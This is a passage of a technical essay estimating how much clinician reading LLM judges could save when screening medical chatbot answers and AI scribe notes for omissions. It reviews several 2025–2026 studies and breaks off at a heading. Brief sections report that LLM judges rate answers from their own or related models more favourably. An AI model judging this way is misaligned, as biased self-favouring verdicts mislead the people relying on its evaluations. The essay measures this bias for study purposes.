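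At a lower prevalence, clinicians read fewer answers but find fewer omissions per answer read. With the AUC 0.85 judge, they read 1.1 flagged answers for each omission they find at 77% prevalence and 10 at 5%. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a positive predictive value below 50%, which would be unacceptable for most diagnostic tests, may be tolerable for a hospital alert if the check is brief and the event is severe.

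### A worked case from mammography

Researchers often test screening software on samples with extra positive cases, because an ordinary sample of the same size would contain too few. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, pooled mammograms from nine earlier studies and scored them from 1 to 10 with the program Transpara. The abstract gives 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer, though the counts in the text add up to 2,654. The paper reports that if radiologists read only examinations scoring above 5, their workload would fall by 47% and they would miss 7% of the cancers.

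The 47% can't be a share of the whole sample. It would amount to about 1,247 examinations. The paper gives separate figures for cancers and for benign lesions, which account for about 253 of these, so the other 994 would have to be normal. That is 81% of the normal examinations. But no single score contained more than 14.9% of the normal examinations, so the five lowest scores can hold 75% of them at most. The 47% does fit as a share of the normal examinations alone, which gives these counts:

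| | Normal | Benign lesion | Cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,233 | 768 | 653 | 2,654 |
| Share scoring 5 or below | 47% | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| Number scoring 5 or below | 580 | 207 | 46 | 833 |

On the researchers' own sample, the reading would fall by 31% and W would be 69%. For a screening population, the 47% is nearly right. If 0.7% of women have cancer and all the other mammograms are normal, W is 0.007 × 0.93 + 0.993 × 0.53, or 53%. Benign lesions would raise W by about 2 percentage points for every 10% of cancer-free mammograms that show one. Anyone who mistook the 47% for a share of the whole sample and then adjusted for prevalence would forecast a 60% reduction in reading.

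In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) later ran the same version of the program on mammograms from 9,581 women screened in Malmö, 68 of whom had a cancer detected by screening. The program gave 53.0% of the mammograms a score of 5 or below, so W was 47%, six points lower than the forecast. Sensitivity was 90% (61 of 68, 95% confidence interval 80% to 95%), compared with 93% in the enriched sample.

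The forecast came close partly because the developers set the scale's scores so that about a tenth of normal screening mammograms would fall into each category. This largely fixes f in any screening population, but an LLM judge's five-point rubric has no similar constraint on f.

The missed cancers were less alike in the two studies. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues suggested that the program misses cancers that are barely visible on a mammogram, and showed one that none of six radiologists had recalled. In Malmö, a panel of radiologists judged six of the seven missed cancers to be clearly visible. The difference probably reflects which cancers each study counted. The Malmö study counted only cancers that ordinary reading of screening mammograms had caught, while Rodriguez-Ruiz's pooled sample included some that doctors had found by touch or ultrasound.

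### When sensitivity and specificity change too

Prevalence usually changes because the cases have changed, so the ROC curve may change too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how this happens in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most conditions are a matter of degree, with a cutoff that separates people who have the condition from people who don't. Tests are most likely to misclassify people close to the cutoff, so sensitivity and specificity depend on how many people are near it.

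In one set of simulations, lowering the average level of the trait reduced prevalence and sensitivity and raised specificity. Sensitivity and specificity also depended on the shape of the trait's distribution. With 20% of people affected, a test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity when the trait followed a single bell curve, but 98% and 99% when affected and unaffected people formed two well-separated groups. Researchers can create this separation by recruiting obvious cases from a hospital and healthy controls from elsewhere.

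Their worked example is a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in people with cold symptoms. A study of clear cases and unrelated controls gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A doctor who applies those figures where 10% of patients are infected would conclude that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection. A study of the general population gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which put the chance at 50%. The test also misses 28% of infections instead of 3%.

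Real tests show the same tendency. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. Across 6,909 accuracy studies in Cochrane reviews, sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where prevalence was higher. The odds of correctly clearing an unaffected person were about half as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest (odds ratio 0.47). A test with 90% specificity in the low-prevalence studies would therefore have about 81% in the high-prevalence ones. These are associations, and prevalence probably reflects differences in the patients, the referral route or the reference standard.

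### Judges tested on weaker or older models

Omissions also vary in degree, and the answers in a test set come from particular models. The five models that answered MedExpert's questions include Llama-2 Chat 7B, a small model from 2023, and OpenBioLLM-70B. A service running a current model would probably see fewer omissions, and the remaining ones might be subtler.

A simple simulation in the style of Usher-Smith and colleagues shows what could follow. Each answer has an underlying degree of incompleteness, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer counts as incomplete above some cutoff. The judge's suspicion score is this degree of incompleteness plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The average degree of incompleteness is set so that 34% of the old model's answers are incomplete, and the judge's threshold is set so that it catches 90% of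 them.

Replacing the old model with a new one could lower the share of incomplete answers to 5% in at least two ways. All answers might improve by the same amount, or they might improve and also become more alike, with half the spread.

| | Old model, 34% incomplete | New model, same spread, 5% incomplete | New model, half the spread, 5% incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the old threshold | 90% | 87% | 83% |
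| W at the old threshold | 60% | 27% | 48% |
| W after resetting the threshold to 90% sensitivity | 60% | 31% | 60% |

The fixed-curve formula forecasts a W of 47% for both new models, but the true figure is 31% for one and 60% for the other. W is lower for the first model because most answers move far from the cutoff and become easier to pass. It is higher for the second because complete and incomplete answers look more alike, and the judge's errors matter more. A service that knows only that prevalence fell from 34% to 5% can't tell which case it is in.

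At the old threshold, both new models reduce workload and sensitivity. The service would see the flag rate fall, which it could easily mistake for an improvement, but it would need labels to detect the loss of sensitivity.

LLM judges can also make the same errors as the model they are judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with the true accuracy of other models on HELM, a general benchmark. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given it too. They underrated more accurate models. If the same pattern holds for judging completeness, a filter would miss more omissions from a weaker model related to the judge and raise more false alarms on a stronger model. These extra false alarms would offset some of the gain in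 specificity that a falling prevalence normally brings. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge separately.

### Labelling a sample of live traffic

The most dependable way to estimate the prevalence in live traffic is for clinicians to label a random sample of answers, both flagged and unflagged. With 540 labels and a true prevalence of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 540), or 0.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 3% to 7%. That is precise enough for planning the workload, because for a judge with an AUC of 0.85, an error of 2 points in prevalence changes W by only about 1 point, provided the ROC curve is right. The interval is less useful for estimating how many answers are incomplete, since 3% and 7% mean 30 and 70 per thousand.

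Once a filter is running, the same number of extra labels can give a more precise estimate of prevalence, because clinicians already read the flagged answers. Suppose the invented judge flags 3,600 of 10,000 answers in a month, and clinicians find that 900 of them are incomplete. They also label 300 answers drawn at random from the 6,400 unflagged ones and find 5 incomplete. At that rate, about 107 of the unflagged answers are incomplete, which brings the total to about 1,007 and the month's prevalence to about 10.1%. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if the 300 labels were drawn at random from all the answers.

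From the same 300 labels, estimated sensitivity is 900 / 1,007, or 89%. But this estimate is based on only five missed omissions, and its 95% interval is about 79% to 96%. A service that needs to confirm 90% sensitivity has to label many more unflagged answers.

### Correcting the flag rate

Labels are expensive, so several researchers have proposed estimating prevalence from the judge's own verdicts. The flag rate won't do by itself. The invented judge flags 36% of answers when only 10% are incomplete, and a judge with its error rates overstates prevalence whenever fewer than 75% of answers are incomplete. If Se and f are known, however, the formula W = f + π × (Se − f) can be solved for prevalence:

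π = (W − f) / (Se − f).

For the invented judge, this gives (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.10, the correct figure. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for LLM judges, with Se and f estimated from a calibration set labelled by both humans and the judge.

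The denominator is J, and it causes trouble when the judge is weak. An error of 1 point in the flag rate becomes an error of 1/J points in the estimated prevalence. Errors in f and Se also enter through J, multiplied by (1 − π)/J and π/J. Squaring these effects and adding them gives the approximate variance,

[W(1 − W)/n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / J²,

where n is the number of live answers, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of complete and incomplete answers in the calibration set. Halving J therefore quadruples the variance if the numerator stays the same.

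The next table applies the formula to 10,000 live answers, 5% of which are incomplete. It uses the calibration set from the earlier examples, which has 356 complete and 184 incomplete answers. The judges are the same as in the first table, each at a threshold fixed beforehand that gives 90% sensitivity.

| Judge | J | Standard error of the estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.66 | 0.14 | 15 points |
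| AUC 0.85 | 0.47 | 5.4 points |
| AUC 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.4 points |
| No judge, 540 random live answers labelled | – | 0.9 points |

With the weakest judge, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 35%, and more than a third of calibration samples would produce a negative estimate. Running the judge on more live answers hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 356 complete answers. Clinicians would have to label about 80,000 complete answers to bring the standard error down to 1 point, even with unlimited live answers and an exactly known sensitivity. Even the judge with an AUC of 0.95 gives a less precise estimate than clinicians would get by labeling 540 live answers instead of the 540 calibration answers.

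Lee and colleagues reduce the variance by choosing which answers to label. They start with a small pilot of about ten complete and ten incomplete answers, then divide the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. At 5% prevalence, nearly all of the remaining labels should go to complete answers. This conflicts with the needs of a service that is also setting a threshold, because incomplete answers are usually the scarce ones for that task.

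Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) favour another method, prediction-powered inference, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. It takes the judge's flag rate on all answers and subtracts the average amount by which flags exceeded true labels in a labelled sample. They prove that in large samples it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its flags carry little information, so with a useless judge the estimate relies on the clinicians' labels instead.

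However, the judge adds little to those labels when prevalence is low. With 540 labelled random live answers, 5% prevalence and unlimited unlabelled traffic, Chen and colleagues' formula implies that the best version of PPI++ reduces the variance by about 18% for the judge with an AUC of 0.95, 4% for the judge with 0.85 and 0.5% for the judge with 0.66.

### Calibration carried from one model to another

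Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the traffic it is describing. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because it allows the calibration set to have a different mix of good and bad answers. The estimate stays unbiased if Se and f are the same in the calibration set and the traffic, which is the fixed-curve assumption again. In the simulation above, a service that kept the old model's Se and f would estimate the new prevalence at an impossible −39% in the first case and a plausible 8% in the second, when the truth is 5% in both.

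Fiedler (2026) tested this kind of reuse on real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions in MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark with known answers. On biology, one of the judges, Mistral Large, was moderately informative about Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) but nearly useless for Gemma's (J = 0.09, with an interval that included zero).

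In the comparison between models, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind) when the models shared one calibration. Raw verdicts also put Gemma behind, but by only 13 points. Calibrating each model separately removed the confident error but made the Rogan–Gladen interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

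Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each answering model, along with the difference in J and its interval. A difference clearly away from zero is a reason not to share calibration, but one near zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics, the interval included zero, yet shared calibration put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

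Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied a larger change, from one type of task to another. They had 13 judges state the probability that an answer was correct, learned an adjustment to those probabilities on one task, and applied it to another, in 1,176 combinations. One method assumed that only the share of correct answers had changed, which is a form of the fixed-curve assumption. It helped when the researchers artificially changed only that share. In the main comparison of 448 real changes of task, its adjusted probabilities were worse than the raw ones 49% of the time, and it was the only method that made them worse on average.

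A simple adjustment learned from 16 labelled answers to the new task did harm only 9% of the time. The tasks included arithmetic, coding and summaries, and most of the judges were small, so the rates may not apply to medical answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new setting from unlabelled answers alone, without assumptions about how the judge's scores relate to the truth there.

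Sixteen labeled answers would not be enough to set a filter's threshold, because at 5% prevalence a random sample of that size contains on average less than one incomplete answer. Adjusting the probabilities without changing the order of the answers does not change W at 90% sensitivity. A service that changes its chatbot's model needs enough new incomplete answers to reset the threshold.

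## What the metric shows for AI judges of incomplete medical answers

Two studies from 2026 tested whether LLM judges can find missing information in medical text. DeLucia and colleagues tested judges on chatbot answers to patients and concluded that the judges were useless for triage. Fox and colleagues tested judges on AI-written consultation notes and found two methods that detect some omissions with few false alarms. Neither study reports the clinician review workload for each judge at 90% sensitivity, but both publish enough figures to estimate it.

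### Fifteen judges of chatbot answers

DeLucia and colleagues built judges from three models: Llama 3.3-70B, a general open-weight model; OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training; and GPT-5 Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. Each model scored answers on the three-point scale, the five-level harm rubric and the checklist. For the scale and the rubric, they also tried a "few-shot" prompt, which adds answers scored by clinicians and an instruction to search for missing information before scoring. That makes five judges per model.

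Practising clinicians wrote MedExpert's questions, which cover prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and marked the omissions in each answer by severity. HealthBench contains 5,000 synthetic conversations, from which DeLucia and colleagues kept the 1,281 that were in English, came from a layperson and contained one question. GPT-4.1 marked the HealthBench answers against clinicians' criteria. This greatly inflates checklist judges' AUCs on that dataset, which range from 0.85 to 0.93, so DeLucia and colleagues set those results aside. The other AUCs are below.

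| Scoring format | Llama, MedExpert | OpenBioLLM, MedExpert | GPT-5 Mini, MedExpert | Llama, HealthBench | OpenBioLLM, HealthBench | GPT-5 Mini, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Three-point scale, few-shot | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Harm rubric | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Harm rubric, few-shot | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
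| Checklist | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | – | – | – |

No judge did much better than chance on MedExpert. Biomedical training didn't help, since OpenBioLLM scored below plain Llama in most settings. The judges were no better at spotting the most dangerous omissions. On MedExpert, their scores were spread about evenly across answers with no, mild and severe omissions.

DeLucia and colleagues report that clinicians would still have to review 90–92% of answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. At that sensitivity, they report about 1.9 false alarms per true alarm on MedExpert and 0.30 on HealthBench. These are the ratios of complete to incomplete answers in the two datasets, so the judges did no better than random selection.

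Few-shot prompts sharply raised the judges' F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity at a single threshold. For Llama with the three-point scale on HealthBench, F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.61, mainly because the judge flagged far more answers. F1 is a poor guide to a filter's value because a judge can score well by flagging indiscriminately. On HealthBench, a judge that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.77, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.87. The best F1 in the study, excluding the inflated checklist results, was 0.83. On MedExpert, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.51, and the best judge scored 0.52.

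Few-shot prompting had mixed effects on AUC in the table, although DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat. GPT-5 Mini's AUC fell on HealthBench with both formats, while Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63 with the three-point scale. Without examples, Llama rarely gave the worst score on that scale. It may have given nearly all answers the same score, in which case ties would have kept its AUC close to 0.5.

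### The same 90% on two datasets

At 90% sensitivity, a perfect judge would save 59 percentage points of reading compared with a random judge on MedExpert, but only 21 on HealthBench. A W of 85% would therefore achieve 8% of the possible saving on MedExpert and 24% on HealthBench.

Each judge's published precision and sensitivity provide a check on the 90–92% figure. On HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini with the harm rubric had a precision of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 0.68, which implies a false-positive rate of 37%. A service could raise the sensitivity to 90% by having clinicians read all flagged answers and a random 69% of the others. The false-positive rate would then be 80%, and W would be 0.77 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.80, or 88%. The next table gives the same calculation for three GPT-5 Mini judges.

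| GPT-5 Mini judge | Precision | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | W at 90% sensitivity | Relative saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, harm rubric | 0.86 | 0.68 | 37% | 88% | 0.11 |
| HealthBench, harm rubric, few-shot | 0.81 | 0.84 | 66% | 87% | 0.13 |
| MedExpert, three-point scale, few-shot | 0.38 | 0.82 | 69% | 85% | 0.08 |

These figures assume that the judge's scores give no further information about the unflagged answers. If the scores of the best HealthBench judge instead followed two bell curves with an AUC of 0.66, W would be 87% and the relative saving 0.16. The judge therefore achieves between a tenth and a sixth of the possible reduction in reading, which is poor but better than chance.

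The gap between 87–88% and the published 90–92% may come from tied scores. In the published figures, GPT-5 Mini reaches 68% sensitivity by flagging scores of 1 to 3 on the harm rubric. A service that flags whole score levels can raise sensitivity further only by also flagging every answer scored 4. Suppose this takes sensitivity to 93% and the false-positive rate to 86%, a point on the same straight line as the estimate above. W is then 91%, which is inside the published range and looks no better than chance, even though a random judge would need a W of 93% to catch as many omissions. The 90–92% could also describe the typical judge rather than the best one. DeLucia and colleagues don't explain how they handled ties or which judge the range refers to.

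They also give no confidence interval. Applying the earlier variance methods to the table gives intervals of about 87% to 88% for the first HealthBench judge and 86% to 88% for the few-shot one, both clearly below 90%. These intervals are narrow because so few HealthBench answers are complete that even a large error in the false-positive rate barely changes W. On MedExpert, the interval is 81% to 89% if the answers are independent, and 80% to 91% with the design effect of 1.8 used earlier. The MedExpert judge also has the most favourable result of 15 judges, so luck probably explains some of its apparent saving.

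The evidence therefore supports a slightly weaker conclusion than DeLucia and colleagues draw. On HealthBench, the best judges separate complete from incomplete answers, but too weakly to save clinicians much reading, and little saving is possible on that dataset anyway. If their ROC curves stayed the same at 5% prevalence, W would be about 80%, which would spare clinicians one answer in ten compared with random selection. On MedExpert, where a good judge could save a great deal of reading, none of the 15 judges shows a convincing saving.

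### Notes with a known missing fact

Fox and colleagues studied AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The AI judges in the study are given the transcript as well as the note, so in principle they can check for everything the note should contain. The study comes from Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools.

To measure detection, Fox and colleagues needed notes in which a particular fact was certainly missing. A model first listed the clinically important facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list. The team then edited an existing note until it covered the list, and removed one fact from this "clean" version to make a flawed copy. Models from two families checked that the fact was gone. They accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because clinical notes often state a fact more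 than once and it still appeared elsewhere.

The main test set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 clean notes. Of the notes with an omission, 150 contain no trace of the omitted fact, 86 keep a fragment of it, and 57 still state it elsewhere.

The team tested eight simple judge designs using GPT-5.4. In half of them, the model checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and in the other half it also checked whether anything important was missing. The designs also varied in whether the model gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and in whether it was asked once or eight times. The team then compared each flawed note with its clean version. Counting ties as half, the flawed note got the worse score 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, depending on the design, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content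 had been omitted.

In practice, a filter must assess each note without an omission-free version for comparison. When the judges scored notes singly, their AUC for omissions was between 0.50 and 0.58, similar to that of the judges of chatbot answers on MedExpert. With false alarms limited to 10%, the best design that gave scores detected 8.3% of the omissions. Rewording the prompt and running an automated search for better prompts changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did not make them usefully better at distinguishing notes with omissions from those without.

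### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when the judge had a list of specific facts to look for. Fox and colleagues' pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and a further check looks again for the absent ones.
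4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions (72 of 293) and flagged 2.7% of the clean notes (3 of 112). The automated search also found a single prompt that tells the model to make its own inventory of facts and then check them. When the model had ample room to reason and every note scoring below 10 out of 10 was flagged, this prompt detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of the clean notes. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

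The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. In comparisons with clean twins on a smaller test set, a plain judge ranked 57% of omission pairs correctly. Giving the judge the pipeline's list raised this to 63%, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

The last step of the pipeline, combining the verdicts, also affects how many omissions are detected. When Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts into a coverage score, one missing fact among 38 hardly changed the average, and the score detected 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts to flag any absent critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

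### Why few false alarms do not make a filter

Among 1,000 notes, 100 of them with an omission, the single prompt would flag 37 of those 100 and 56 of the others, so clinicians would read 93 notes. The 907 unread notes would include 63 with an omission, or about 7%, compared with 10% of all notes. A clinician would therefore have little more reason to trust an unflagged note than one picked at random.

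This kind of detector is useful where nobody would otherwise review the notes, because most of the omissions it catches would have been missed and it wastes little time. Fox and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate at the 90% sensitivity that a filter might need. One of their judges, which flags a note if even one of about 62 unaudited facts isn't fully covered, detected 99.0% of omissions but flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

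The other published results still give an estimate of the workload. As before, the calculation assumes that clinicians read every flagged note and enough randomly chosen unflagged notes to bring sensitivity to 90%. The first five rows use the constructed notes, and the last three use real notes from commercial scribes.

| Judge | Detection | False alarms | False alarms at 90% sensitivity | W at 10% prevalence | Relative saving |
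|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 88% | 88% | 0.02 |
| Pipeline, critical facts only | 24.6% | 2.7% | 87% | 87% | 0.03 |
| Pipeline, critical and supporting facts | 59.0% | 35.7% | 84% | 85% | 0.06 |
| Single prompt with fact inventory | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85% | 86% | 0.05 |
| Checklist of about 25 items | 67.7% | 50.9% | 85% | 85% | 0.06 |
| Real notes: best simple design | 29.9% | 9.8% | 87% | 87% | 0.03 |
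| Real notes: pipeline, critical facts only | 51.7% | 22.4% | 84% | 85% | 0.07 |
| Real notes: single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% | 63% | 65% | 0.30 |

A judge's own scores could improve on random choice if they contained further information about the unflagged notes. The pipeline's verdicts on less important facts probably contain some. The single prompt's scores contain almost none, because every note it leaves unflagged in a given run has the top score of 10. A service that flags all notes with the same score together would therefore have to send every note to a clinician to get beyond 36.9%.

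The judges also missed most omissions in the constructed notes where the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of these 57 notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4. Even if the single prompt caught every other omission, its sensitivity would be 82%, short of 90%. Fox and colleagues deliberately built enough of these cases to measure, and they are the omissions that lose the least information. A service could reasonably exclude them, but it should decide this before setting its required sensitivity.

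The relative saving is also larger when only critical omissions count as positive. The single prompt detected 58.9% of these, which gives a relative saving of about 0.14 at 90% sensitivity if the false-alarm rate remains 6.2%. This is similar to the saving from the best judges of chatbot answers on HealthBench.

### Thresholds on real notes

The real notes came from three commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran three of their judges, with thresholds unchanged, on 87 notes in which a panel of AI models had confirmed an omission and 174 in which earlier checks had found no fault. Detection and false-alarm rates rose for all three judges. The pipeline's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%, and the single prompt's from 6.2% to 44.2%.

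The likely cause is that real notes are less complete throughout, while each constructed note lacks one chosen fact. The pipeline checked about the same number of facts per note in both sets, but it judged 2.0 per note absent in the real set and 1.1 in the constructed set. Flagging every note that scored below 10 had worked so well on the constructed notes because the single prompt gave 90% to 94% of the clean ones a perfect 10. It gave a 10 to only 56% of the faultless real notes.

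Fox and colleagues count this as a failure of the thresholds because they consider a detector usable only if it flags no more than 10% of clean notes. With a new threshold chosen on the real notes, the single prompt detected 32.2% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. For a filter, however, the original threshold gives the best result in either study. At 10% prevalence, clinicians would read 48% of the notes and catch 85% of those with omissions. Raising sensitivity to 90% by also reading a random sample of the unflagged notes would increase W to 65%.

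The detection rate is based on only 87 notes, so its 95% interval runs from 76% to 91%. Those notes also contained 284 confirmed faults of all kinds, an average of more than three each, and the prompt detects added or altered content very well. It may have flagged many of the notes for something other than the omission. If so, its sensitivity would be lower for notes that are accurate but incomplete. Some of the 174 supposedly faultless notes probably had omissions that nobody had found, so the true false-alarm rate may be below 44%.

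The false-alarm rate also varied across the three scribes, from 30% to 71%. At 10% prevalence and 85% sensitivity, clinicians would read 36% of the notes at the lowest rate and 72% at the highest.

### From consultation notes to chatbot answers

Fact-checking may work less well for chatbot answers because there is no transcript from which to list the facts. DeLucia and colleagues' checklist judges use a similar procedure. For MedExpert, a model drafted about six criteria for each question, and the judges' AUCs were 0.50 and 0.51, about the level of chance.

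One explanation is that, without a transcript, the models couldn't identify the facts a safe answer needed. HealthBench, whose criteria came from clinicians, could have tested this explanation, but its inflated AUCs make it impossible to tell how much a good list of required facts helps.

The scoring may also be at fault. DeLucia and colleagues used the share of criteria met, which gives a missing emergency warning the same weight as any other item. Fox and colleagues' results suggest grading the criteria by severity and flagging any answer that fails a critical one. DeLucia and colleagues did not test this approach, and it would help only if the criteria included the critical items.

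### Judges that agree with physicians

Other studies have found that LLM judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 40 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. GPT-4.1 answered each question, and three physicians decided by majority whether its answer agreed with the specialist's. They found that 20 of the 40 answers agreed.

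The best judge, DeepSeek R1, had an F1 of 0.89 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.90) against the physician majority. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's kappa with each physician was between 0.55 and 0.65, while the physicians' kappas with one another were between 0.34 and 0.59.

These figures are enough to reconstruct the judge's errors. With 20 cases of each kind, a kappa of 0.75 means 35 correct verdicts out of 40. An F1 of 0.89 is then possible only if all five errors are of the same type. Wu and colleagues coded concordant answers as 1, so the F1 presumably treats those as the positive class. If so, the judge approved all 20 concordant answers and 5 of the 20 discordant ones.

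As a filter for bad answers, the judge would have a sensitivity of 75% (53% to 89%) and no false alarms. To reach 90% sensitivity, clinicians would have to read 60% of the answers it had approved. W would be 75% in this sample, compared with 45% for a perfect judge, a relative saving of one-third. This is a better result than any judge achieved in DeLucia and colleagues' study, but it is based on 40 cases, and the judge had a specialist's answer to compare against.

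Wu and colleagues also tried splitting the AI's answer into claims and checking each against the specialist's answer, but this did worse (kappa 0.40). Unlike Fox and colleagues' pipeline, this method starts from the AI's answer, so it can detect unsupported claims but not omissions.

MedQADE is a much larger set of German medical questions, with 19,000 short answers from five models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compares nine LLM judges with ten physicians who marked answers as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.69 with their consensus, while the average physician had a kappa of 0.71 with the consensus of the other nine.

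The questions come from flashcards with one gap to fill, so the answers are unlike a chatbot's advice to a patient. An answer that leaves out necessary information counts as incorrect, but Philipp and colleagues don't report omissions separately. As on HELM, judges tended to be lenient towards related models. Four of the five judges that marked their own model's answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did.

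*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to designing a filter. Its MedVAL method trains a judge on synthetic errors to assign each text one of four risk levels. Text at the lowest level needs no expert review, while text at the top two levels requires it. Across ten models, training raised the average F1 for separating safe from unsafe text from 66% to 83%, measured against physicians' ratings of 840 outputs. The best performance was statistically no worse than a single expert's on a subset rated by several physicians.

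MedVAL mainly tests whether a text, such as a summary of a radiology report, is faithful to its source, and omissions are one of several types of error. Only 135 of the 840 outputs are answers to patients' questions. The four risk levels allow three thresholds, so Aali and colleagues could calculate W from their data, but W can't be calculated from an average F1.

Kappa doesn't determine W either. When half of the answers are incomplete, kappa equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. A judge that catches 70% of incomplete answers and wrongly flags no complete ones then has a kappa of 0.70, and so does a judge that catches 95% and wrongly flags 25% of complete ones. If both give only yes-or-no verdicts, W at 90% sensitivity is 78% for the first and 57% for the second. Philipp and colleagues' judges give only verdicts, so each has a single point on the ROC curve. The judges could abstain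 on doubtful answers, but Gemini 3 Flash never did, while physicians abstained more often on harder questions.

The favourable results suggest that the near-chance AUCs on MedExpert are not typical of LLM judges in medicine. Wu and colleagues gave their judge a specialist's answer alongside the one it was marking, and most of MedVAL's tasks supply a source text. But DeLucia and colleagues' judges had only the question and the answer, as a filter on a live chatbot would.

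### How old the tested models are

The most capable of the three judges that DeLucia and colleagues used was GPT-5 Mini, in a version from August 2025. That version is 16 months old as of December 2026, and far stronger models are now available. Fox and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning in their simple designs to keep costs realistic.

Some of the results suggest that a stronger judge would do better. With a large reasoning allowance, one of the simple GPT-5.4 judges ranked 67% of omission pairs correctly, up from 57%. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a simple prompt, detected 19% to 21% of omissions at false-alarm rates of 1% to 4%. No simple GPT-5.4 design matched this, but Gemini can't run without some reasoning, so it isn't clear how much of the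 difference comes from the model itself.

The low savings in both studies therefore apply to particular models and settings, and may be out of date for the best judges of late 2026. The clinicians' annotations for MedExpert and HealthBench are public, as are Fox and colleagues' constructed notes, so a researcher could calculate W and its interval for a newer judge without asking clinicians to label anything.

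## When the labels are imperfect or not independent of the judge

A researcher who reuses those annotations also inherits their errors, which affect the sensitivity in a workload figure far more than the share of answers flagged. The researcher can count the answers that a judge flags at a given threshold without any labels, but needs labels to show that this threshold catches 90% of the incomplete answers. In a reported W of 40% at 90% sensitivity, the 40% may therefore be exact even if the judge's true sensitivity isn't 90%.

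### Apparent sensitivity

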